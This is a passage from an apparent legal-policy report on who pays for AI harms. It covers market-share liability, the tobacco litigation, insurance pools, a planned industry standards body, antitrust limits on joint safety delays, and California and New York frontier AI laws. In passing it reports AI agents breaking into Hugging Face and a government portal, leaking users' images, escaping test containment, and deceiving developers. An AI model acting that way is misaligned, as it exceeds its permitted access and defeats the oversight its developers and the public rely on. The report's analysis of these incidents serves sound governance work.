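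Three of the seven judges in *Sindell* dissented, objecting that a company might have to pay even though it probably had nothing to do with the victim's injury. In the example, there is a 60% chance that A didn't make the product. The majority answered that each company's payments would roughly match the harm done by its own products. If A made 40% of the pills, it probably caused about 40% of the injuries, so the errors should even out over many cases.

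That answer works only if there are many victims and the products are equally dangerous, and AI may not meet either condition. Suppose company A has 40% of the market for AI models, but its safeguards make its model only a quarter as likely as its rivals' to help with an attack. A would cause about 14% of the attacks and still pay 40% of the damages. If there were only one disaster, the errors could not even out.

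More importantly, AI companies keep records that can help trace a harm to its source. OpenAI itself linked the Hugging Face attack to its agents, and it has since admitted that its agents also leaked 53 ChatGPT users' images and broke into a non-public Australian government portal, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. When the source is known, there is no reason to make other labs pay in proportion to their market shares.

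Open-weight models are the most likely exception, since a criminal can run one privately and its developer will have no log. Even in those cases, a developer's market share is a poor estimate of the chance that its model was used, because criminals may prefer a model with few sales and weak safeguards.

Better record-keeping would solve more of this problem than market-share liability. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would make developers keep logs, test results and incident reports for at least six years after release. If a developer couldn't produce them, a court could assume the missing records would have counted against it.

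### The tobacco companies' deception

Tobacco is the fullest precedent for making an industry pay. In 1953, as the public became worried about smoking, the presidents of five large American cigarette companies met and hired a public relations firm. According to the D.C. Circuit's 2009 appeal ruling in *USA v. Council for Tobacco Research, et al* (usually called *United States v. Philip Morris*), they agreed that no company would seek an advantage by suggesting that its cigarettes were less risky than others.

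On 4 January 1954, the tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country. They said they believed their products were not harmful to health, and promised to fund research. For more than forty years, the industry kept saying that the link between smoking and cancer was an open question.

The tobacco companies already knew that cigarettes were dangerous. In a brief in *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, the Department of Justice quotes the trial court's finding that they had documented many carcinogens in cigarette smoke by the time of the Frank Statement. According to the brief, they also put more than $600 million into the Tobacco Institute, a trade group that denied the dangers for them. A senior Philip Morris executive later explained that raising doubts gave smokers a "psychological crutch".

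The federal government sued tobacco companies in 1999 under a racketeering law that Congress had passed to fight organised crime. The trial lasted nine months and included almost 14,000 exhibits. In 2006 the trial court found that the companies had run a joint enterprise to defraud smokers, and the appeals court largely agreed in 2009.

The government failed to prove that the companies had deliberately avoided feasible designs for less dangerous cigarettes, so the trial court faulted them more for lying about the product than for how they made it. An appeals court had already ruled that the racketeering law didn't let the government take the companies' profits, so the trial court instead ordered them to stop making false claims, publish corrections and open their documents to the public.

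Liggett, a smaller cigarette maker, admitted that smoking was addictive and caused cancer, restricted its own advertising, and helped the authorities pursue its rivals. The court found that Liggett had withdrawn from the conspiracy and issued no order against the company. Liggett met something close to Howard McGary's condition for escaping a group's blame, although it remained liable for its earlier conduct.

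The money came from a separate set of lawsuits, in which the states sought to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. On 23 November 1998, the four largest manufacturers signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states, according to the Public Health Law Center's *The Master Settlement Agreement* (2019). The other four states had settled separately. The companies accepted limits on their marketing and agreed to pay at least $206 billion over the first 25 years, according to the Prevent Coalition.

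Smaller manufacturers could join the settlement or stay out. Those that joined early paid only on sales above roughly their existing market share. Those that stayed out were free of the new advertising rules, as the state's attorney general told the North Dakota Legislative Assembly (1999). But state laws made them put money for every cigarette they sold into a reserve fund for future claims. An analysis for the Alaska Legislature explained that this was meant to stop them from undercutting the companies that were paying.

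The settlement's text (Idaho Attorney General, 2018) also contains an adjustment that can reduce the signatories' payments if they lose sales to companies that didn't sign. This protected the large companies from some of the competition the settlement might have caused. A small company that had never taken part in the deception could reasonably complain that it was setting money aside because of what its larger rivals had done.

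A similar settlement with AI labs could spread the cost of harm across the industry, but the states would have a much weaker case. The medical costs of smoking exceeded $50 billion a year by 1993, while most of the harm people fear from AI hasn't happened.

Deceit would also be much harder to prove. The tobacco companies jointly denied a danger they knew about, whereas the leading labs have often warned the public about theirs. A lab can be honest about the risk and still be careless, but a weak safety standard is not in itself fraud. To follow the tobacco precedent, a government would need evidence of something like an agreement among the labs to call their tests secure when they knew about escapes.

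The deceit claims so far concern only OpenAI. Florida accuses it of suppressing internal safety warnings and deceiving users (Fortune, 2026), and California accuses it of misleading people about its testing. Proving either claim would not show that OpenAI's rivals took part in the deceit.

Proving what a company knew can also be difficult. The appeals court in the tobacco case doubted that a court could establish an intent to defraud by combining what different employees knew. It didn't have to decide, because senior executives had approved statements that contradicted their own companies' research. At OpenAI, the people who led the July response didn't know what their colleagues had seen in May. That may be enough to blame OpenAI for carelessness, but it wouldn't show that anyone lied.

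The labs also have not agreed to avoid competing on safety. Anthropic advertises its caution and hopes that rivals will copy it. If the labs promised one another never to claim that their models were safer than a rival's, they would repeat a central part of the 1953 agreement.

### Sharing the cost of a disaster

Lawsuits of this kind take years and depend on evidence of wrongdoing. Several proposals would instead settle in advance who pays after an AI disaster. Most borrow from the nuclear industry's Price-Anderson Act.

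The act combined private insurance, shared risk and a federal backstop, as *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) explains. Today the operator of each large reactor buys about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more than that, all the operators contribute up to about $160 million for each reactor they run, regardless of who caused the accident. These two layers provide about $16 billion in total, and Congress has to decide what to do about any damage beyond that.

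Trout (2024) proposes a similar system for frontier AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. Developers would be liable for catastrophes up to a cap, even if they had been careful, and would have to carry insurance. Only the developer would be liable, so victims couldn't sue other companies over the same disaster. Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would lead them to do less instead.

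Insurers would probably have to form a pool to cover such large risks, and Trout expects pooling to make them useful as private regulators. A pool with no competitors can pay for safety research without a rival benefiting, and it has a reason to inspect the labs and lobby for stricter rules.

A mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it covers, could do much the same. One nuclear mutual requires its members to join INPO, the industry's inspection body. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) favours a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, for the few largest AI developers, and thinks one won't appear unless the law requires such insurance. He works for a company that insures AI risks, so he has an interest in the answer, although he says the company didn't fund the research.

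Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, goes further by proposing that if a lab can't pay for a catastrophe it caused, all the other frontier labs must cover the rest, in proportion to how risky each of them was. If a lab did $100 billion of harm and could pay only $60 billion, three rivals that account for 50%, 30% and 20% of the remaining risk would pay $20 billion, $12 billion and $8 billion. Each lab would then have a financial reason to watch the others.

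The obvious objection is that careful companies would pay for careless ones. A lab might also take more risks if it expected its rivals to share the cost, a problem economists call moral hazard. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cites evidence that the American terrorism insurance programme, which relies on a federal subsidy, has had this effect.

Friedman would reduce the problem by making the rivals pay only after the responsible lab had run out of money. In the example, the careless lab would lose everything it has, as it would under current law, but rivals, rather than the victims, would bear the remaining $40 billion. This addresses the worry about moral hazard well, but it doesn't make the charge fair to a careful rival.

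Adjusting the shares for risk would help only if somebody could measure how careful a lab was. Friedman suggests a formula based on computing power, the size of a company's models and its revenue from AI. These mostly measure how large a lab is, so a careful large lab could pay more than a careless small one. Grades like those INPO gives nuclear plants would be fairer, but AI has no equivalent inspectors yet. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* also warns that insurers might not agree on what counts as an AI incident.

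A narrower approach would share liability only among companies that worked on the same AI model. A second model bill, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), covers disasters that cause, for example, 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage. All the frontier developers that helped to build the model would be jointly and severally liable, even if they had been careful, and could divide the cost according to how much each had contributed to the harm. Limiting liability in this way spares careful labs from paying for unrelated companies' mistakes, but it also gives them no financial reason to improve a weak standard they share with those companies.

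Friedman's plan does give them that reason, and it is more defensible if the labs that pay can also influence the labs that take risks. A company that must pay for a disaster its rival causes should at least be able to demand an inspection of that rival beforehand. Friedman expects labs to negotiate common safety practices and outside audits. He thinks competition law would probably allow such agreements, but suggests the statute include an explicit exemption to remove any doubt.

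## Standards bodies and competition law

Friedman's plan assumes that rival labs could agree on common safety practices. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are already planning a standards body where they could do so. People hurt by an AI model might sue the body, claiming that its standard was careless, and companies might sue it, claiming that their rivals had used it to restrict competition.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

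The idea comes from a July 2026 essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful models before their public release. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he expected industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need first-rate technical staff and a lot of computing power. He modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers.

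The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three labs were discussing the plan before Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. OpenAI confirmed three days later that it was working on the idea with the other two. The labs first wanted a body with federal oversight, but a draft White House executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, so they decided to go ahead alone.

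According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the Authority, whose name is tentative, would set standards for pre-release tests, reports of safety incidents and the certification of outside auditors. Nobody has said what it could do to a company that ignored them. The name and planned tasks come from anonymous sources and could change, but OpenAI's statement leaves little doubt about the basic plan.

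Enforcement will matter more than the quality of the tests. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, says that outside testers can find a model's faults but can't change a company's behaviour by themselves. Somebody also has to report failed tests and make the company fix the faults.

The Authority's membership is uncertain beyond its three founders. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Hadas Gold, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea. Two weeks later, Trump signed the accord that Zuckerberg had reportedly drafted. Elon Musk has suggested a different scheme, in which American and Chinese labs test one another's models. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel"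 under the guise of safety.

The Authority's last reported launch target was the end of 2026 or early 2027. The signatories of the White House accord have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December, so they may choose their auditors before the Authority can certify any. Congress could also act before the Authority launches. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Two of the bills would leave the testing to independent organisations, and the Authority or its certified auditors might want that work.

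### What FINRA has that the Authority lacks

FINRA is private, but its power comes from Congress. A 1938 law allows associations of brokers to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. Nearly every firm that trades securities with the public must now belong to such an association, which in practice means FINRA. A firm that FINRA expels therefore usually has to leave the business.

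| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Federal securities law | None planned |
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokers | No legal duty to join |
| Approval of rules | The SEC approves most changes and can amend the rules itself | No government role |
| Penalties | Fines, suspensions and expulsion | Not set out |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then to a federal court | Not set out |

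Compulsory membership solves the problem in the two-lab game, where a strict lab loses customers to a lax one. Unlike a careless broker, who can't escape FINRA's rules by resigning, a careless lab could stay out of the Authority. Customers or insurers might press labs to join by insisting on certified models, but only if they trusted the certificate.

Government supervision also protects FINRA from lawsuits. Courts have generally held that nobody can sue it for damages over its work as a regulator, and that competition law does not apply where it would conflict with the SEC's supervision. The protection depends on that supervision. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to a Texas broker without telling him why. The Supreme Court ruled for him under competition law, partly because the SEC had no power to review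 the exchange's action. If the three labs went ahead without federal oversight, they would lack both this protection and the power to make rivals join.

Supervision doesn't always make self-regulation work. In 1994, two economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market hardly ever quoted some leading shares in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit on each trade high. In 1996 the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor, the dealers' self-regulator, for failing to police them and made it spend another $100 million on enforcement. The self-regulator had protected its members, but the SEC could discover this and punish it.

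Mark, the Effective Altruism Forum writer, proposes copying the supervised model for AI. Each member company would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by a government agency, and labs would lend technical staff to the committees that wrote the audit rules. He accepts that the industry might capture such a body, but replies that the labs already influence policy through less visible lobbying. That is a fair point, but a captured body that certifies models could do more harm than lobbyists, because people would rely on its certificates.

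### When a standards body owes a duty to victims

Suppose the Authority approves a weak method of isolating models during tests. A lab uses the method, and an agent escapes and shuts down a hospital's equipment, injuring patients. The patients could sue the lab for negligence. To hold the Authority liable too, they would have to show that it owed them a duty of care even though they had never dealt with it.

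American courts often start from the rule that someone who carelessly performs a task that protects others can be liable for physical harm if the carelessness increased the danger, if they had taken over a duty that somebody else owed the victim, or if the harm happened because people relied on them. Courts disagree about whether writing a standard counts as such a task.

The leading case for victims is *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996). William Snyder caught HIV from a transfusion during heart surgery in New Jersey in August 1984, before there was a test for the virus itself. Blood banks could have screened out many risky donors with a test for signs of past hepatitis, but the association had advised against using it routinely. A jury put 30% of the blame on the association, and the Supreme Court of New Jersey upheld the verdict. The association inspected and accredited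 blood banks, and state and federal regulators relied on its standards. The court wrote that the association had "sought and cultivated" responsibility for safe blood, which society had not forced on it.

In 1999, a California appeals court reached the opposite result in *N.N.V. v. American Association of Blood Banks*, a case about a child who had also been infected by a transfusion in 1984. The association had the same influence, but the court gave more weight to how unsettled the science had been at the time and found that the association owed no duty.

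Courts have also split over whether a trade association is liable for injuries linked to its swimming pool standards. The National Spa and Pool Institute published minimum standards for the size and shape of pools with diving boards. In *King v. National Spa and Pool Institute* (1990), the Supreme Court of Alabama held that the institute owed a duty to the people who used such pools, because it had volunteered to write the standards and could foresee that careless ones would injure somebody. In *Meneely v. S.R. Smith* (2000), a Washington State appeals court went further and upheld a verdict that made the institute pay $6.6 million. A teenager had been paralysed after diving into a pool with a combination of board and depth that the standard allowed. The institute knew of research showing that some divers could hit the bottom of such a pool, but it had neither changed the standard nor warned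 anyone.

In the 1980s, trial courts in New York and New Jersey dismissed similar claims against the same institute because it couldn't force manufacturers to follow its standards. Another New York court gave the same reason in a case about a man killed by an exploding tyre.

| Decision | Body | Control over the industry | Knowledge of the danger | Duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beasock* (New York, 1985) | Tyre and rim association | None | Not decisive | No |
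| *Howard* (New York, 1986) and *Meyers* (New Jersey, 1987) | Pool institute | None | Not decisive | No |
| *King* (Alabama, 1990) | Pool institute | Little, but builders used its standards | Harm was foreseeable | Yes |
| *Snyder* (New Jersey, 1996) | Blood bank association | Strong: it inspected and accredited | Serious warnings | Yes |
| *N.N.V.* (California, 1999) | Blood bank association | Strong | Science too unsettled | No |
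| *Meneely* (Washington, 2000) | Pool institute | Little, but makers relied on it | It knew of the research | Yes |

A body's control over its members and its knowledge of the danger explain most of these results, though neither is always enough. A body with little formal control can owe a duty if companies follow its standard in practice and it knows the standard is dangerous. A powerful body may avoid liability if experts genuinely disagreed about the danger.

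The Authority would resemble the blood bank association more than the tyre association if it tested models or could punish its members. It would also learn about dangers early if labs had to send it their incident reports. After several such reports, it would struggle to argue that an escape during testing was unforeseeable. A claim in California, where most of the leading labs are based, would still have to overcome *N.N.V.*, and the Authority would certainly point to scientific disagreement about AI risk. That defence would be weaker in a claim about containing agents than in one about predicting what future models might do, because agents have already escaped.

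Certifying models would probably increase the Authority's risk of liability. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* because the magazine had given the shoes its seal of approval. If the Authority certified auditors instead, it would be one step further from the victim, and a claim against it would be harder to make.

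These rules encourage a cautious standards body to stay weak. Courts are less likely to hold it liable if it only publishes advice that members can ignore than if it inspects labs and punishes them. Congress could remove this incentive by giving the body immunity in exchange for government supervision, as with FINRA. Otherwise, its founders will have legal as well as commercial reasons to keep its powers vague.

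### Agreements to hold safety down

The Sherman Act of 1890, the central statute of American competition law (or "antitrust"), forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Price-fixing is the best-known example, but companies can also break the law by agreeing not to compete on safety.

In January 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers and their trade association of conspiring since 1953 to hold back equipment that would have reduced smog. The companies had agreed to share their patents on pollution controls, which looked like co-operation in the public interest. According to the government, they had also agreed not to install a new device until all of them were ready, and had delayed some devices they could have installed sooner. Without the agreement, one carmaker might have installed a device early, showing regulators that the others could too.

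The carmakers settled that October without admitting wrongdoing. They promised to end any such agreement and to license the relevant patents free of charge. The settlement did very little for the people who had breathed the smog. When farmers sued over damaged crops, a federal appeals court ruled in 1973 that they couldn't recover antitrust damages, because their losses were too remote from the market in which the carmakers had restrained competition.

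The European Commission decided a similar case in July 2021. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had held technical meetings about systems that clean diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. Between 2009 and 2014 they agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how much fluid a car would use, and each let the others know that it wouldn't clean its exhaust much better than the law required. The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission punished the companies for agreeing to limit technical progress, although they hadn't fixed prices and their cars may have met the legal standard.

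However, the Commission had no objection to some of the carmakers' other joint work, such as a standard shape for the AdBlue filler neck and common quality standards for the fluid. Similarly, AI labs can usually agree on a minimum level of monitoring for agents during tests, but they can't legally agree not to exceed it. They would also face legal trouble if they agreed to delay a new safeguard until the slowest lab was ready.

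There is no public evidence that the leading labs agreed with one another to weaken their safety commitments. Four of them weakened or dropped their promises to pause, but companies can lawfully make the same choice separately, even if each is watching the others. A regulator would need evidence of an agreement, such as messages or minutes.

### Standards that shut out rivals

A standard can also be too strict, or strict in a way that suits whoever wrote it. In the late 1970s, most American buildings ran their electrical wiring through steel tubes, and plastic tubes were a cheaper alternative. The National Fire Protection Association was to vote in 1980 on whether to allow plastic tubes in its electrical code, which many states and cities adopted as law. Steel companies recruited 230 people, including a sales director's wife, to join the association and attend the meeting, and told them how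 to vote. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

A steel company packed a private standards body's meeting with its supporters. A maker of plastic tubes sued, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, which was tripled under competition law. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld the steel company's liability. Companies can generally lobby a government together without breaking competition law, even for selfish reasons, but the court refused to extend this freedom to packing a private body's meeting. Labs can therefore safely lobby Congress together for a strict law, but they have to be more careful when they write the same rule themselves.

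In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the standards body itself was liable. Hydrolevel sold a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive at its main competitor was vice-chairman of the society's committee that interpreted the boiler code. He helped draft a question to the committee, and the chairman answered it in a way that suggested Hydrolevel's device was unsafe. The competitor's salesmen then showed the answer to customers. The society hadn't approved the scheme or gained from it, but it had given these volunteers its authority, so it was responsible for how they used that authority.

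Both cases are warnings for a body whose experts would mostly come from the labs. Suppose the Authority required every developer to be able to switch off its model after release. No open-weight model could pass, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. The rule might be justified for the most dangerous models, but it would also remove some of the founders' cheapest competitors. A court would ask whether the Authority had evidence that the rule was necessary, and whether open-weight developers had had a fair chance to argue against it. A voting rule that left smaller firms with no power, like the one requiring 6 of 11 votes, would count against the Authority.

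### Which safety agreements are lawful

Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, without considering their benefits. They judge most others by the "rule of reason". The challenger must first show that an agreement harms competition, usually by proving that the companies have market power. The companies can then argue that the agreement benefits competition, for example by giving buyers reliable information about quality. If they succeed, the challenger can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have worked as well.

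*Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (Hovenkamp, 2026) applies these rules to AI. Herbert Hovenkamp, one of the most influential American antitrust scholars, points out that about 600 private organisations set standards in the United States, and that courts have mostly tolerated them since a 1925 Supreme Court case about maple flooring. The Supreme Court became much more suspicious in the 1960s, but judges now apply the rule of reason to genuine standard-setting.

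His main example is *Eliason*, a case about commercial refrigerators. A private foundation refused to approve a company's design, and the company sued. The court sided with the foundation because its requirements were objectively reasonable and manufacturers could read them before selling anything. To win, a company had to show that the standards body had discriminated against it in favour of competitors, or that the whole scheme was "manifestly anticompetitive and unreasonable".

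Hovenkamp is much less hopeful about a "naked" agreement to restrain innovation, one that isn't part of any wider useful project. He cites the ruling in the smog case and argues that profit-maximising companies can't be trusted to choose the pace of innovation that is best for everyone, and will probably choose a much slower one. He allows that a sufficiently powerful threat might change the courts' minds.

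The distinction is harder to draw than it sounds, because Hovenkamp also accepts that members of a standards body may agree not to use a product that the body has found unsafe. A demanding safety test could slow the labs down as much as an open agreement to go slower. Compare three rules that the labs might adopt:

- No member releases a model until it has passed a published containment test.
- No member trains a model above a certain size until somebody has developed a reliable containment test.
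- No member trains a larger model before 2028.

The first rule is ordinary standard-setting, since any lab that passes the test can go ahead. The third is close to a bare agreement to limit output. The second lies in between, and its legality would depend on whether the missing test was a real obstacle or an excuse. Amodei's proposed limits on the pace of progress are closer to the second and third rules, which is why he wants the government's support.

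A safety justification may not make such a rule legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true. It held that under the rule of reason, courts consider only how an agreement affects competition, and an industry can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is bad for the public.

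As of July 2026, the labs have no common containment standard. Competition law is a poor excuse for this, because they could almost certainly have written one openly and lawfully. It is a better excuse for their not having agreed to slow down.

### The dispute over an antitrust exemption

Legal risk can discourage even lawful co-operation. Suppose three labs delay their models together for safety reasons, and a court later decides that the delay was illegal and cost customers $1 billion. The damages triple to $3 billion. The customers can collect all of it from one lab, and under a 1981 Supreme Court ruling that lab can't make the other two repay their shares. A lab that saw only a 5% chance of losing would still face an expected cost of up to $150 million for a precaution that mostly benefits other people.

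Congress has been considering an antitrust exemption since at least June 2026, when Representative Bob Latta proposed one in an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), part of the annual defence bill. Ashley Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation. On 23 July, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a separate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026).

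The Banks–Schiff bill would exempt two kinds of co-operation. Companies could share information and help one another with serious AI security risks, which include theft by hostile states, AI assistance with weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over a model. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI to reduce those risks, if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice explaining the danger and the planned restriction. In either case, a company claiming the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of its conduct had another purpose.

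The Justice Department would lose some of the control that the June version gave to the government.

| | Latta's amendment (June) | Banks–Schiff bill (July) |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives notice of a joint delay | The Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission | The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division |
| Who can ask a court to stop it | Either agency | The Attorney General |
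| What defeats the exemption when the government goes to court | Either agency determines that the companies are acting in bad faith or are unreasonably anticompetitive | The companies can't prove their purpose, or the Attorney General shows that their actions would probably increase AI security risks overall |

Neither version requires the companies to wait for approval, so they could start a joint delay as soon as they had sent the notice. The notice would also be exempt from public disclosure. The Banks–Schiff bill explicitly excludes price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts from its protection for sharing information, but it doesn't repeat this exclusion for joint delays. That may be because any joint delay restricts supply to some extent. Even so, outsiders would find it hard to tell a real safety delay from one that suited the companies.

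The sponsors mostly promoted the bill as a defence against China. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, begins with foreign labs that copy American models by sending them millions of queries, and names the Frontier Model Forum as a place where companies could share warnings. Google is the only leading lab on its list of endorsers, which also includes several AI safety groups. One of these groups, Encode AI, argued that companies "lose the excuse for staying silent" once they can co-operate without legal risk.

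Schnabel and Crane also argue in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) that the bill would stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate co-operation. Tim Schnabel leads the Law Reform Institute, which endorsed the bill.

The labs have already shared some of this information through the Forum without an exemption. In 2014, the federal competition agencies said that properly designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to break the law. The exemption for sharing information would therefore mostly remove doubts about borderline cases, while the exemption for joint delays would make a much bigger difference.

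Critics suspect the labs' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". Hovenkamp reports that Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, thinks existing law can deal with dangerous AI products. In a letter to senators on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups asked Congress to let the government, rather than AI companies, set binding safety standards. Some groups, including the Future of Life Institute, Encode AI and the Alliance for Secure AI, supported both the letter and the bill. The two positions are compatible because labs could co-operate under an exemption until the government had its own standards.

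In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reported the views of a panel of antitrust experts. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not say who the experts were or how many took part, so the results are only a rough guide. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would help. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another cited the engineers' society case and objected to letting agencies weigh safety against competition, because companies could then ask them to weigh many other social goals. This expert preferred guidance because an agency can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. At least one respondent accepted the case for an exemption or guidance to cover any explicit co-ordination.

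A 2004 federal statute gives standards bodies some protection under competition law. Courts must judge a body's standard-setting by the rule of reason, and a body that notifies the agencies owes only actual damages instead of triple. The companies that take part don't get the protection against triple damages. To qualify, a body needs open procedures, a balance of interests, a right of appeal and decisions by consensus. The Authority could qualify if it gave smaller developers and outsiders a real say, but probably not if three labs wrote its standards in private.

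A government limit on the pace of AI would avoid most of the problem, because labs that obey a law aren't making an agreement with one another. The draft SAFE AI Act, one of the three bills before Congress in December, would let a federal agency limit how fast a company's models improve. But Hashim and colleagues note that most of the act's measures would take 18 months to take effect. An exemption for joint delays would be useful in the meantime, and safer if the Justice Department had to approve each delay and publish its reasons.

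The labs could also seek guidance under current law without waiting for Congress. A company can describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask for a "business review letter", which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the agreement. The letter doesn't stop customers from suing, and several of the Chamber's experts worried about slow or unreliable agencies. But a lab that blames competition law for the lack of a shared precaution will be more convincing if it has asked for a letter.

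## How duties differ between large and small developers

A statute avoids the trouble with competition law and can also give large companies heavier duties than small ones. California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law that sorts developers by the computing power they use, and the two states also sort them by revenue.

### Which developers the laws cover

Nobody can measure how dangerous a model is before training it, so legislators count the arithmetic operations that go into training instead. A common estimate is

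training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and only those it uses at each step count. Tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. The American laws apply above 10^26 operations, and the strictest European duties apply above 10^25, a tenth as many.

| Model | Estimated operations | Above the American threshold? | Above the European threshold? |
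|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (37 billion parameters in use, 14.8 trillion tokens) | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Meta's largest Llama 3.1 (405 billion, 15.6 trillion) | 3.8 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| Hypothetical model (2 trillion, 15 trillion) | 1.8 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model above the threshold (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It is also a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue matters because a lab with modest sales can have a rich parent, as xAI has in SpaceX.

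New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same two tests. The version legislators passed in June 2025 instead covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes with its sponsors. A 2026 amendment put the revenue test into law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amendment also delayed enforcement until January 2027.

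Even the "smaller" frontier developers are not very small. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million. A start-up with ten employees is unlikely to come under either American law unless investors have given it a very large sum.

### What each law requires

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
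|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Lighter duties | All frontier developers: publish basic facts about each model, report critical incidents, don't mislead people about catastrophic risk | The same | All general-purpose models: keep technical documents, respect copyright, summarise the training data |
| Heavier duties | Large frontier developers: publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise risk assessments | The same, and also register and help pay for the regulator | Models with "systemic risk": evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect them from theft |
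| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In both states, only large frontier developers face the penalties in the table. In California, SB 53 requires a smaller frontier developer to publish seven basic facts about a new model, such as its release date and intended uses, and to report critical incidents, but sets no fine for failing to do so. The law also lets employees who handle serious risks sue any frontier developer, large or small, that retaliates against them for reporting a danger.

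New York's rules are slightly tougher than California's. California requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" subjects like danger thresholds and outside testing, while New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Every three months, large developers must normally send both states a summary of the risks from their internal use of AI. In California a developer can set a different reasonable schedule itself, but in New York the regulator must agree. New York's regulator can also make new rules about what companies must report.

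New York is still setting up its AI regulator. The office hired its first full-time employee in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the office opened registration on 10 November and that an Illinois law, SB 315, starts in 2027. A week after registration opened, New York's attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

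OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face exposed a large gap in California's SB 53. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state decided the incident didn't meet the threshold for a mandatory report. The law covers loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured. It covers other harm only if it results from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. New York copied these definitions, so its shorter reporting deadline would probably have made no difference.

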